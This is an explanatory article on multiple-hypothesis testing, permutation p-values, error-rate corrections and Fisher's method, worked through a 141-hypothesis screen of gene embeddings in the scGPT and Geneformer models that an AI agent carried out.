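# Multiple-hypothesis testing and selective reporting in large exploratory analyses of model representations

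## Testing many hypotheses on one set of representations

Multiple testing is the statistical problem that arises when researchers run many significance tests on the same data. When there is no effect to find, a single test at the customary 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. After a hundred such tests, a few false alarms are nearly certain, and they look just like real discoveries. Statisticians have had remedies since the early 1950s. The problem now matters a good deal in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, because a network's internal numbers are easy to search and researchers seldom know in advance which patterns to look for.

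### One extraction, many tests

A neural network processes its input in successive layers. At each layer, it encodes an input, such as a word or a gene, as a vector of numbers called a representation (or embedding). Researchers can treat these vectors as points in a space and ask which genes lie close together, whether the points form clusters or rings, and whether two networks arrange the same genes similarly.

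Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, asked 141 such questions, mainly about scGPT, a 12-layer network that other researchers had trained on the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov fed it cell profiles from a public atlas of human tissue and averaged each gene's vector over all the cells to get one vector per gene at each layer. Extracting these vectors takes the most computation, but it is done only once because all later analysis is arithmetic on the stored vectors.

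An analyst can do these calculations in many ways. The distance between two genes can be measured in a straight line, along a path through neighbouring genes, or by how easily a random walk gets from one to the other. For the random-walk distance, Kendiukhov tried four settings of the walk's length and kept the best. The analyst can then compare the distances with any of several databases of known gene relationships. The analyst also has to test each hypothesis under more than one set of conditions. Kendiukhov used three tissue domains (lung, immune tissue and a second lung dataset) and three seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choice of which genes enter the sample and how they divide into training and test sets. Kendiukhov also separated training genes from test genes in two ways, by holding out either the regulators or the genes they regulate.

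Testing one hypothesis on every combination of layer, domain, seed and split produces 12 layers × 3 domains × 3 seeds × 2 splits = 216 rows of results. At that size, 141 hypotheses would produce 30,456 rows, but some experiments in the screen were smaller. One of its better-supported findings uses only four layers, and therefore 72 rows.

The 216 rows provide fewer than 216 independent pieces of evidence because they all describe the same network, neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, and the three seeds draw genes from the same pool. If a chance pattern appears in one row, it will probably appear in several others.

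Searches in language models can be even larger. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used an SAE with 32,768 features for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. If someone tested every feature for a correlation with the sentiment of film reviews, and none had any, about 1,640 would still look significant at the 5% level.

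### P-values and their floor

A null hypothesis is the claim that an effect is absent, for example that distances between gene vectors are unrelated to gene regulation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test gives a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of cases.

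In *The ASA Statement on p values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) give the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value measures how poorly the data fit one specified model, so it can change completely when the model changes. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data. In a companion screen of scGPT, *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026), ring-like structures among the gene vectors were significant in 11 of 12 layers when compared with vectors whose features had been shuffled. When they were compared with randomly rewired networks of neighbours, in which each gene kept its number of neighbours, 0 of 24 tests were significant.

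For statistics as unusual as these there is rarely a textbook formula for the p-value, so researchers build the null distribution themselves. They shuffle the data in a way that destroys the claimed structure, compute the score again, and repeat. Let B be the number of shuffled datasets and b the number of them that score at least as high as the real data. The permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

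With 200 shuffles, of which 3 match or beat the real score, p = 4/201, or about 0.02.

The ones are added because, if the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is one more member of the set of B + 1 datasets, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among them. Its chance of ranking highest is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give, however large the effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal proofs and the conditions under which the formula is exact.

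Many researchers have used b/B instead, which can come out as zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of testing 30,000 genes, none of which differs between two groups of samples, with 1,000 permutations for each gene. Around 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and these false findings will remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, since zero is below any threshold.

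In the gene-embedding screen, Kendiukhov used 20 to 24 shuffles per condition for one kind of null and 120 to 200 for another. The smallest p-values that counting shuffles can give are therefore 1/21 to 1/25 (0.048 to 0.040) for the first and 1/121 to 1/201 (0.0083 to 0.0050) for the second. Yet for the rings in lung tissue, with 20 shuffles per condition, the paper reports p = 0.006 at the strongest layer. That value must come from more than counting, such as fitting a curve to the shuffled scores or pooling shuffles from several conditions. Its accuracy then depends on how well the curve or pool describes the tail of the null distribution, which 20 shuffles barely sample.

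### How false positives accumulate

Suppose all 141 null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, each at the 5% level. The expected number of false positives would be 141 × 0.05, or about 7. The probability of no false positives would be 0.95^141, or about 0.0007, so the probability of at least one would be about 99.9%.

Only the second of these figures depends on the tests being independent. If the tests overlap, the average number of false positives is still 7, but they occur in clusters. In the extreme case where all 141 tests are the same test, there is a 95% chance of no false positives and a 5% chance of 141. Consistent results across overlapping tests are therefore weaker evidence than the same results across independent tests.

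A search can be designed to control either of two standard error rates. Both are defined over a family, meaning the set of tests over which the researcher wants to control errors, though what belongs in that set is open to dispute. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the findings declared. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it as a criterion to control. If V is the number of false positives and R the number of findings, FWER is the probability that V ≥ 1, and FDR is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio set to zero when there are no findings.

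A researcher who declares 20 findings, of which 2 are false, has failed by the family-wise standard and has a false share of 10%. If a single false claim would spoil the conclusion, the researcher should control the family-wise rate. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the FDR with cases such as drug screening in mind, where a second round of experiments will check the candidate chemicals and a few false leads do little harm. The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study, so a 5% rate does not mean that at most 5% of the findings on a particular list are false. When every null hypothesis is true, any finding makes the false share 100%, so the two error rates are equal.

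### Three corrections on one list

If six tests gave p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.026, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.600, five would pass at 0.05 without correction. The Bonferroni and Holm methods would control the family-wise error rate at 5%, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method would control the false discovery rate at 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
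| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Findings | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests and compares every p-value to the result. Here the limit is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only the p-value of 0.002 passes. The chance of at least one false positive is no more than the sum of the six tests' individual chances, so it stays within 0.05 whether or not the tests are independent.

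The procedure in Holm's *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979) starts with the same limit but relaxes it after each p-value that passes. The smallest p-value must be at or below 0.05/6, the next 0.05/5, the next 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.002 passes, 0.009 passes against 0.010, and 0.026 fails against 0.0125, which leaves two findings.

Holm's method, like Bonferroni's, keeps the chance of rejecting any true null at or below 5%. To see why, suppose four of the six nulls are true. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of those four has a p-value at or below 0.05/4 is at most 5%. Otherwise, all four lie above 0.05/4. Since only two nulls are false, the procedure reaches its first true null by the third step, when the limit is 0.05/4 or stricter, and stops there. The same argument works for any number of true nulls. Holm's limits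 are never below Bonferroni's, so his method rejects every null that Bonferroni's rejects. In Holm's illustration, with ten tests and two effects of middling size, Bonferroni's method detects both with probability 0.439 and Holm's with probability 0.565. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better and suggest that researchers may have neglected it because it is usually described in terms of rejecting hypotheses rather than p-values.

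Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure starts instead with the largest p-value and moves down until one is at or below its limit, which is (i/6) × 0.05 for the p-value at rank i. That p-value and all smaller ones count as findings. Here 0.600 and 0.045 exceed their limits, but 0.030 is below its limit of 0.0333. This gives four findings, including 0.026, even though it exceeds its own limit of 0.025.

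That last step makes sense when the list is considered as a whole. With a cutoff at 0.030, six true nulls would produce on average 6 × 0.030 = 0.18 false positives, which is 4.5% of the four findings and within the 5% allowed. With a cutoff at 0.045, they would produce 0.27, which is 5.4% of five findings and over the limit. The procedure picks the largest cutoff that keeps this ratio within 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that it works for independent tests, but tests on one network are generally not independent.

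The choice of correction method can determine whether a study's headline result counts as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments, whose investigators had reported lower mortality based on p = 0.0095. Mortality is not among the three findings that remain significant under the Bonferroni correction, but the false discovery rate procedure adds it as a fourth.

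The floor on permutation p-values matters a good deal here. If the 141 hypotheses counted as one family with one test each, Bonferroni's limit would be 0.05/141, or 0.00035, and a permutation test would need at least 2,819 shuffles to reach it. With 200 shuffles, no effect could reach it, however large. Holm's procedure has the same limit at its first step, so it could not declare any findings either. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with 200 shuffles could declare findings only in groups of 15 or more. Ways around this include running more shuffles, combining p-values from several tissues by Fisher's method, and comparing the best score of a search with the best scores of the same search on shuffled data.

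### Exploration, confirmation and the missing denominator

Exploratory work looks for hypotheses, while confirmatory work tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed beforehand, using data other than the data that suggested it. If a search of 141 true null hypotheses produces 7 false positives, retesting those 7 on fresh data at the 5% level will produce about 0.35 false positives on average. The second stage also needs a correction for only 7 tests instead of 141.

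*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an automated search followed by human investigation. The automated loop tried many combinations of biological target, feature type and geometric method, and rejected dozens of branches before finding a positive signal. The human authors then investigated that branch closely, using the same quantitative quality standards. Fixing standards in advance guards against loosening them to fit a result, but it doesn't correct for the number of attempts made to meet them. Closer study of the selected branch confirms the signal only to the extent that the data are new.

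In selective reporting, readers learn what was found but not everything that was tried. Suppose a paper reports eight results, all at p < 0.05. If only eight tests were run, chance alone would produce 0.4 such results on average, so it is unlikely to explain all eight. With 141 tests, chance alone would produce about 7. The eight p-values could be identical in both cases, so readers can't distinguish them without knowing how many tests were run. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they conducted and every p-value they computed. Without this, they say, the reported p-values are "essentially uninterpretable".

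Researchers can fail to report how many tests they ran without being dishonest. Enkhbayar lists habits of interpretability research that hide this number, such as picking out autoencoder features that look interpretable and reporting correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons. Kendiukhov did better than most, publishing the outcomes of all 141 hypotheses, about 70 of them decisively negative. But 141 is the number of hypotheses, so it doesn't include the four walk lengths tried within one of them.

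### Why the largest effects are too large

Searching through many hypotheses distorts the size of effects as well as their number. In the gene-embedding screen, the usual measure of effect size is ΔAUROC, the gain over a baseline in the probability that a method ranks a true gene pair above a false one. As an invented example, suppose five geometric measures each have a true gain of 0.02, and each estimate is independently off by 0.03, upward or downward with equal chance. Each estimate is then either 0.05 or −0.01, and is right on average. But a researcher who reports the best of the five will report 0.05, two and a half times the true gain, unless all five errors are negative, which happens in an average of one search in 32.

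Larger searches make this worse. If 141 measures have the same true size, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the largest estimate will be around 0.10.

Correcting the p-values does not reduce this bias and can make it worse. In the same example, an estimate must exceed about 0.05 to be significant at the uncorrected 5% level, and about 0.10 to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 141 tests. Both thresholds are well above the true gain of 0.02, so any estimate that passes is an overestimate, and the stricter threshold lets through only the largest overestimates. The bias is small when the errors are small compared with the real differences between effects, but one cannot tell whether this is the case from the winning estimate alone. That requires a second measurement on data not used in the selection, which in this example has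 an expected value of 0.02.

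## The screen of 141 hypotheses about gene embeddings

Kendiukhov posted the 141-hypothesis study as a preprint on 25 February 2026, and PLOS ONE published a revised version on 17 July. The revision keeps the same design, null models and main results, and adds a test on kidney tissue and corrections for multiple testing. In both versions, Kendiukhov argues that the embeddings have real geometric structure, but that much of it weakens as the null models get stricter.

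### A search run by a language model

OpenAI's language model Codex 5.3 ran the search in two roles. As "executor", it took a hypothesis, wrote a program to test it on the stored gene vectors, ran it and reported effect sizes, p-values and a pass or fail. As "brainstormer", it read all the results so far and proposed two to four hypotheses for the next round, so nobody fixed the list in advance. The loop ran for 53 rounds. The first failed, and the other 52 tested 141 hypotheses. In the journal version, Kendiukhov reports a total running time of about 16 hours on one workstation.

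Kendiukhov sorts the hypotheses by topic into nine "families", which are not families in the statistical sense. Some are about rings, clusters or curvature among the gene vectors. Others are about which measure of distance best identifies genes that regulate each other, whether the geometry shows the direction of regulation, or whether two networks arrange the same genes similarly.

### The two networks and the three tissues

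All the cells in a body have nearly the same genes but use them to different degrees, and sequencing can measure how active each gene is in a single cell. Developers trained scGPT and Geneformer on these measurements from many cells. The training hides some of a cell's genes and has the network predict them from the rest. To predict them well, the network must learn which genes tend to be active together, so its gene vectors probably reflect shared activity, whether or not they reflect anything else.

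Each of scGPT's 12 layers encodes a gene as 512 numbers, according to *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing*. In the screen, Kendiukhov used an 18-layer version of Geneformer, mainly to compare it with scGPT on the roughly 320 genes per tissue that both models cover. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* contrasts Geneformer's input, a list of a cell's genes in rank order, with scGPT's gene tokens. Geneformer's developers explain in *Current opinions on large cellular models* that they pretrained it on about 30 million cells.

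The lung and immune cells come from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human tissues. The third domain, external lung, comes from a separate lung atlas that Kendiukhov did not use for tuning. A pattern that belongs to lung tissue should appear in both lung datasets, so the external data provide a simple check. A typical experiment used 160 to 350 genes and first reduced each gene's vector to between 10 and 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the genes differ most.

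### Known gene pairs and held-out genes

Testing whether the geometry reflects biology requires known biological relationships to compare it with. Most of the screen's hypotheses concern transcription factors, which are proteins that raise or lower the activity of target genes. Kendiukhov took known factor–target pairs from DoRothEA, which grades each pair by confidence, and TRRUST, which records whether the factor activates or represses the target. The screen also used STRING for data on which proteins interact and the Gene Ontology for data on which genes share a function. From the 42nd hypothesis onward, the agent also used OmniPath, a collection of signalling interactions from the literature, to weight pairs by confidence.

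These databases list what biologists have studied. If two genes regulate each other but nobody has recorded it, the screen counts them as a false pair, and a measure that correctly ranks them highly gets a lower score.

Many of the hypotheses involve training a classifier on some gene pairs and scoring it on others, with either the transcription factors or the targets held out. Kendiukhov counts a finding as robust only if it holds in both splits and in all three tissues. He writes that the two splits together ensure that no gene appears in both the training and test pairs.

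Passing both of the screen's splits does not show that a pattern carries over to entirely new genes, because each split holds out only one partner of the pair. When the factors are new, the same target can still appear in training with one factor and in the test with another. When the targets are new, the same factor can appear in both. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested how much this matters for a simpler measure, the angle between two gene vectors. The gain in AUROC held up when either the factors or the targets were new, but fell to at most +0.003 when both were. The screen's own measures might do better.

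### What each null model keeps and destroys

The weakest control is the feature shuffle, which randomly permutes each coordinate's values among the genes, independently of the other coordinates. Each coordinate keeps the same set of values, but a gene's new vector combines values from many other genes, so the original distances, clusters and rings disappear. A score that beats this null shows only that the coordinates depend on each other in some way, which is almost always true of a layer in a trained network.

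Label permutation keeps the vectors fixed and randomly reassigns which gene pairs count as regulatory, without changing the number of such pairs. This breaks the link between the geometry and the database, but it also breaks the link between the labels and every other property of the true pairs. Suppose very active genes lie close together in the network and make up most of the database. The real labels would then score higher than the shuffled ones even if the network contained no information about regulation.

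Degree-preserving rewiring starts with a graph that links each gene to its nearest neighbours, usually 12. Some genes, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. The procedure swaps links so that every gene keeps its number of links but gets different neighbours. If the rewired graphs score as high as the real one, the number of links per gene is enough to explain the score, and the score is not evidence that it matters which genes are neighbours. The rings that were significant against shuffled features failed this test all 24 times.

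Coexpression matching addresses what Kendiukhov calls the strongest known confound. Two genes are coexpressed if their activity rises and falls together across cells. Coexpressed genes tend to have similar vectors, and a factor and its target are often coexpressed, so regulatory pairs can have similar vectors merely because they are coexpressed. Kendiukhov therefore sorted the gene pairs into 25 groups, using five bins for coexpression and five for number of links, and shuffled the labels only within each group. Strongly coexpressed pairs keep their share of true labels, so the shuffled data retain most of the advantage that coexpression gives. To beat this null, the geometry has to separate true pairs from false pairs that are about equally coexpressed. With only five coexpression bins, pairs in the same group can still differ somewhat in coexpression, so a little of the confound can remain.

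The order from weak to strict is only a rough guide, because rewiring and coexpression matching test different explanations. A signal can pass either and fail the other.

### Diffusion distance under a stricter null

The results for diffusion distance, the screen's random-walk measure, show how much can depend on the choice of null model. Kendiukhov found that it raised the AUROC for ranking regulatory pairs by 0.017 over the baseline, or about 17 more correct rankings in 1,000 comparisons of a true pair with a false one. The gain was significant in all three tissues, with combined p-values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹¹.

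Against the coexpression-matched null, the gain shrank to +0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissues. About half of the apparent advantage therefore came from coexpressed genes tending to lie close together. The tiny p-values did not rule out this confound, because they measured how poorly the data fit a null model that omitted it. More cells or shuffles would have made the p-values smaller without removing the confound.

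In the journal version, Kendiukhov also adjusts for coexpression, the number of links each gene has, and two other measures of distance. The gain falls to +0.0035, a fifth of the original. One passage says the gain remains significant in three of the six domain-splits, while another says it does so only in immune tissue. Immune tissue has only two domain-splits, so at least one of these statements must be wrong or refer to a different analysis.

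### The strict max-null audit

In the strict max-null audit, Kendiukhov stops choosing among null models and uses whichever sets the highest threshold. Suppose a measure has a ΔAUROC of 0.030, and the 95th percentiles under three null models are 0.010, 0.022 and 0.034. Its null-gap is +0.020 against the first and +0.008 against the second, so a researcher who used either one could report a success. The measure fails the strict audit because its strict margin is 0.030 − 0.034 = −0.004.

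A signal passes the audit only if it beats every null model at the 5% level. The audit needs no correction for the number of null models, since adding another can't make passing easier, but it doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. If one of the null models fully explains a signal, that signal has up to a 5% chance of passing a single comparison. With one comparison for each of 141 such signals, up to 7 would pass on average. Kendiukhov describes the audit in the journal version as "strictly more stringent than Bonferroni in interpretation". But the audit protects against confounds rather than the luck in a long search that Bonferroni's method guards against, and a result can pass either one and fail the other.

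The audit is the last of the 141 hypotheses, H141. Its average margin was −0.005, so on average the strictest null model could account for the signal. Margins were positive in 15 of 25 rows but in only 3 of 9 domain-split groups. The rows that failed therefore missed by more, on average, than the others passed. The average margin was +0.012 in immune tissue, −0.008 in lung and −0.023 in external lung.

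Kendiukhov does not explain why there are nine groups, when three tissues and two kinds of split would make six. Three seeds per tissue would give nine, and so would a third kind of split.

Some of the narrower failures could be noise. The feature-shuffle null uses 20 to 24 shuffles, so its 95th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores and can vary a good deal from run to run. Taking the highest of several uncertain thresholds tends to select one that is too high by chance. The same bias inflates the best result of a search, but here it makes a real signal more likely to fail. This could explain the failure in lung, where the margin was −0.008, but it is a less convincing explanation for external lung.

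### From 141 hypotheses to fewer than 15

Kendiukhov summarises the whole screen as a funnel:

| Stage | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Tested | 141 |
| At least directionally positive | about 40 |
| Above the primary null | about 27 |
| Said to survive the strict audit | fewer than 15 |

Of the rest, about 70 were decisively negative and 30 inconclusive. The primary null is the main control for each hypothesis, and it differs between hypotheses. The 27 therefore include some signals that beat only a feature shuffle and others that beat a much harder control.

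The chart of outcomes covers 111 of the 141 hypotheses, of which 27 were positive, 21 inconclusive or partial, and 63 negative. Kendiukhov leaves out the other 30 as methodological variants that span several topics, such as tests of whether the rings are stable. If the 27 positives in the chart are the same 27 as in the funnel, none of the omitted hypotheses passed its primary null. But the paper's table of main findings rates a test of the rings' stability as robust. Either that test is in the chart, or the two counts of 27 cover different hypotheses.

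The last step of the funnel has the least support. Neither version of the paper lists the survivors or gives a strict margin for any hypothesis except H141. The count cannot come from the 25 rows of H141, because a single earlier hypothesis, H91, had 72 rows. Kendiukhov says that the strongest signals exceed every null family "tested against them", which is a weaker claim than exceeding every null family in the study. Kendiukhov refers readers to a project repository for the raw results, but from the paper alone, a reader cannot tell whether there were 14 survivors or 5, or whether any of them passed in all three tissues, as the study's own definition of robust requires. Kendiukhov's figure of "roughly 10%" for the robust share is best treated as an unverified upper limit.

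The corrections for multiple testing in the journal version seem to point the other way. Kendiukhov reports that 84 of the 141 hypotheses pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and 67 pass Bonferroni's. Only about 40 were even directionally positive. About 70 were decisively negative, so at least 13 or so of the 84 must come from that group. A few of these may be strong effects in the wrong direction. For example, one measure of curvature ranked true pairs below false ones, with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.39, where chance is 0.5.

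A more general reason is how Kendiukhov obtained the p-values. Where a hypothesis had no p-value, Kendiukhov counted how often it passed the null-gap criterion and calculated the probability of at least that many passes if each had a 5% chance. A hypothesis that passed in three of six domain-splits would get p = 0.002, despite failing in the other three. The calculation also treats overlapping results as independent. H141 passes both corrections, although its average margin is negative. If its 25 rows were independent, the probability of 15 or more passes would be less than one in a trillion. A small p-value of this kind shows that a hypothesis passed more than 5% of the time, which is a much weaker result than holding in every tissue. The 84 and the 67 are therefore based on a weaker standard than the funnel's, and they give no reason to raise the count of robust findings.

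### Why immune tissue stands out

The concentration in immune tissue also appeared before the audit. Kendiukhov lists three earlier hypotheses that were significant only there, including the adjusted version of diffusion distance, and offers two explanations that could both be true. Immune cells have distinct regulatory programmes for T cells, B cells and myeloid cells, which may produce clearer geometric patterns than the less sharply divided programmes of lung tissue. Biologists may also have recorded immune regulation more completely, in which case gaps in the databases could be hiding a real signal in lung tissue.

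In the study of angles between gene vectors, Kendiukhov also broke the results down by cell type. The gain was +0.066 in one type of T cell, +0.042 in another and +0.034 in B cells. Within the lung, the largest gain was +0.009, in macrophages, which are immune cells. The two types of lung-lining cell had gains of +0.006 and zero, neither distinguishable from no effect. This would fit a difference between cell types better than one between organs, but the gap between +0.009 and +0.006 is too small to be strong evidence. The breakdown also can't separate the two explanations, because immune genes could be both better organised and better studied whichever organ the cells are in.

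The same study suggests that the weak lung signal may also have been partly due to the measure. With the plain angle between vectors, the gain in both lung datasets was only +0.001. When Kendiukhov first subtracted the average gene vector and combined all 12 layers, the gain rose to +0.028 in lung and +0.027 in external lung, compared with +0.042 in immune tissue. Kendiukhov looked for a better measure after the first had failed in lung, which is itself a form of search, but the new measure improved the results in every tissue. Kidney, which the agent had never searched, had the largest gain, at +0.122. None of these gains has been through the strict audit, but they make it less likely that only immune tissue has a signal.

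### The published negatives

Kendiukhov helpfully reports the failures in detail. At least 15 hypotheses had raw gains above 0.03 that vanished under stricter nulls. One curvature measure was positive in all 24 rows, with an average ΔAUROC of +0.079, but did not exceed the null threshold in any of six domain-splits. Another hypothesis had a gain of +0.112, among the largest in the screen, but passed in only one of six. A measure based on triangles of neighbouring genes gained only +0.026 but passed in all six. Ranking these three by raw effect size would have put the two failures first.

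Other negative results rule out ideas that later researchers might otherwise try. The gene vectors do not have the tree-like geometry that would suit a hierarchy. The number of dimensions in which the vectors vary locally was related to regulation in the genes used for fitting, but including it made predictions for new genes much worse. Both results still depend on the databases, and Kendiukhov cautions that some negative results may reflect missing annotations rather than missing structure.

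## Combining p-values across tissues with Fisher's method

Kendiukhov tested most hypotheses in three tissues and often combined the resulting p-values into one using Fisher's method. This lets weak evidence from several tissues add up. It can also produce a p-value below the minimum possible in a single permutation test, since three tests with 200 shuffles each can give a combined p-value as low as 0.000018.

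Fisher's method tests the global null, the hypothesis of no effect in any tissue. A small combined p-value is therefore evidence of an effect in at least one tissue, whereas the claim of interest in the screen is usually that a pattern holds in every tissue. The method also assumes that the tests are independent, but they all use the same trained networks.

### How the method works

If a null hypothesis is true and the test statistic is continuous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fisher's method takes the natural logarithm of each of the k p-values, adds them up and multiplies by −2:

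X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

Smaller p-values contribute more. A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to the total, 0.05 adds 6.0 and 0.001 adds 13.8.

To turn X² into a p-value, we need its distribution when all k null hypotheses are true. A single term, −2 ln p, exceeds a value t when p is below e^(−t/2), which happens with probability e^(−t/2). A chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of two squared independent standard normal variables, exceeds t with the same probability. The sum of k independent terms therefore has the same distribution as the sum of 2k such squares, so X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

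Because 2k is even, the tail probability has a simple formula. Let w be the product of the p-values and L = −ln w. Then

combined p = w × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

The product w is too small to serve as the p-value, because many different sets of p-values have a product that low. With two tests, the p-values are the coordinates of a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The points whose coordinates multiply to w or less fill an area of w(1 + L), which is the formula for k = 2. Two p-values of 0.1 therefore combine to 0.01 × (1 + 4.61) = 0.056, not 0.01. Each additional test adds a term to the bracket.

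For three tissues with p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20, the calculation is:

- w = 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0008
- L = −ln 0.0008 = 7.13
- combined p = 0.0008 × (1 + 7.13 + 7.13²/2) = 0.0008 × 33.6 = 0.027

Only one of the three p-values is below 0.05, but together they are significant. Permutation p-values take only certain values, so they aren't perfectly uniform under the null hypothesis. This makes Fisher's method slightly conservative, because a valid p-value is never more likely than a uniform value to fall below a given level.

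### The p-value for cross-model alignment

Kendiukhov's top-ranked finding in the screen, H24, compares how scGPT and Geneformer arrange the same genes. Kendiukhov used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two sets of vectors are most correlated. The average correlation along these directions was 0.80. For 72% of genes, the closest vector from the other model belonged to the same gene. The combined Fisher p-value across the three tissues was 3.17×10⁻⁵.

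Three p-values of 1/161 would give that number. Their product is 2.396×10⁻⁷, L is 15.24, and the bracket is 1 + 15.24 + 116.19 = 132.4, so the combined p-value is 3.17×10⁻⁵. A p-value of 1/161 is the lowest a test with 160 permutations can produce. The reported figure may therefore mean only that, in each tissue, the real data gave a more extreme result than all 160 shuffled datasets.

The lowest possible combined p-value would be 3.23×10⁻⁵ with 159 permutations per tissue and 3.12×10⁻⁵ with 161. Only the lowest value for 160 permutations rounds to 3.17×10⁻⁵, provided that H24 used between 120 and 200 permutations, as the screen's label-shuffling tests did, with the same number in each tissue and the usual (b + 1)/(B + 1) formula.

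This is still an inference, because the paper gives no permutation count for H24, and the range for label shuffling may not apply to it. H20, a simpler comparison of the two networks, has a combined p-value of 1.6×10⁻⁵, slightly lower than three tests with 200 permutations can reach. H20 must therefore have used either more permutations or another way of calculating p-values. If H24 used 1,000 permutations, p-values of 5/1001, 6/1001 and 8/1001 would also combine to 3.17×10⁻⁵. The p-values for each tissue would resolve this, but the paper prints only the combined one. Its summary table gives p < 10⁻⁵ for H24, which contradicts the text.

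If the three tests did return their smallest possible p-values, the combined p-value depends on how many permutations Kendiukhov chose to run. With the same data and still no shuffle matching the real score, 20 permutations per tissue would have given a combined p-value of 0.0056, and 1,000 would have given 2.4×10⁻⁷. The evidence that the two networks are aligned would still be good, since none of 480 shuffled datasets scored as high as the real one. But it would be a mistake to rank H24 above another finding because its p-value is smaller.

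### One strong tissue is enough

If one tissue has a p-value of 10⁻⁶ and the other two have 0.5, the product is 2.5×10⁻⁷ and the combined p-value is 3.3×10⁻⁵. That is almost the same as for H24, although two of the tissues show no sign of an effect. Fisher's method is working correctly, because the global null is false if even one tissue has an effect, but it would be a mistake to describe the result as significant "across three tissues".

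Three hypotheses in the screen have this kind of pattern. H31 tested whether diffusion distance still helps identify regulatory pairs after adjustment for other variables. H48 tested whether scGPT and Geneformer share small recurring patterns of regulation, and H62 tested a way of aligning the networks using known biology. For each hypothesis, Kendiukhov found a robust effect in immune tissue but in neither lung dataset. The paper gives no lung p-values, but the table below shows what Fisher's method would have produced if they had all been 0.5.

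| Hypothesis | Immune p-value | Combined p-value if both lung p-values were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| H31, adjusted diffusion distance | 6.8×10⁻⁸ | 3.0×10⁻⁶ |
| H48, shared regulatory patterns | 3.1×10⁻⁴ | 0.0043 |
| H62, alignment using known biology | 0.001 | 0.011 |

All three would have been significant at the 5% level. Kendiukhov reported the tissues separately for these hypotheses, which revealed the concentration in immune tissue. According to the paper, the alignment scores for H24 were well above their null values in all three tissues, so the result does not seem to depend on a single tissue, which the combined p-value alone could not have shown.

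### Layers, seeds and tissues are not independent

Dependence between tests can make the combined p-value far too small. Suppose a researcher runs one test, gets p = 0.05, and copies the result 12 times, once for each layer of scGPT. Fisher's method combines the 12 copies into a p-value of 1.1×10⁻⁶, although they contain no more information than the original.

The effect on the false-positive rate is also large. With 12 identical tests, the combined p-value falls below 0.05 whenever the single p-value is below about 0.22, so the false-positive rate is about 22% instead of 5%. The combined p-value falls below 0.001 about 12% of the time. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) calls the result of ignoring dependence "severe size distortion", where size means the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

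The layers of a network can be nearly identical. Each layer of scGPT adds an update to the vectors from the previous layer, so most of their content usually remains. *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, the companion screen, reports an average correlation of 0.929 between consecutive layers in the order of genes along the main axis of variation.

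That study also tested whether a few directions in scGPT's gene vectors separate transcription factors from their targets. The directions separated them in all 12 layers, with p < 0.01 from 100 permutations, so each layer's p-value was 1/101, the smallest value possible. Fisher's method would combine these 12 p-values into about 4×10⁻¹³. The study doesn't combine them, and if the layers were nearly identical, the correct combined p-value would be closer to 0.01.

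The genes selected by different seeds also overlap. For example, two random samples of 240 genes from a pool of 320 share 180 genes on average. The cells and the database of known pairs also stay the same across seeds.

Tissues give more independent information because their cells differ. But Kendiukhov passed the cells from every tissue through the same trained network, which starts from the same stored vector for each gene, and compared the results with the same databases. If genes that regulate each other lie close together in the network's general arrangement, they may do so in every tissue. The two lung datasets probably overlap more with each other than either does with immune tissue.

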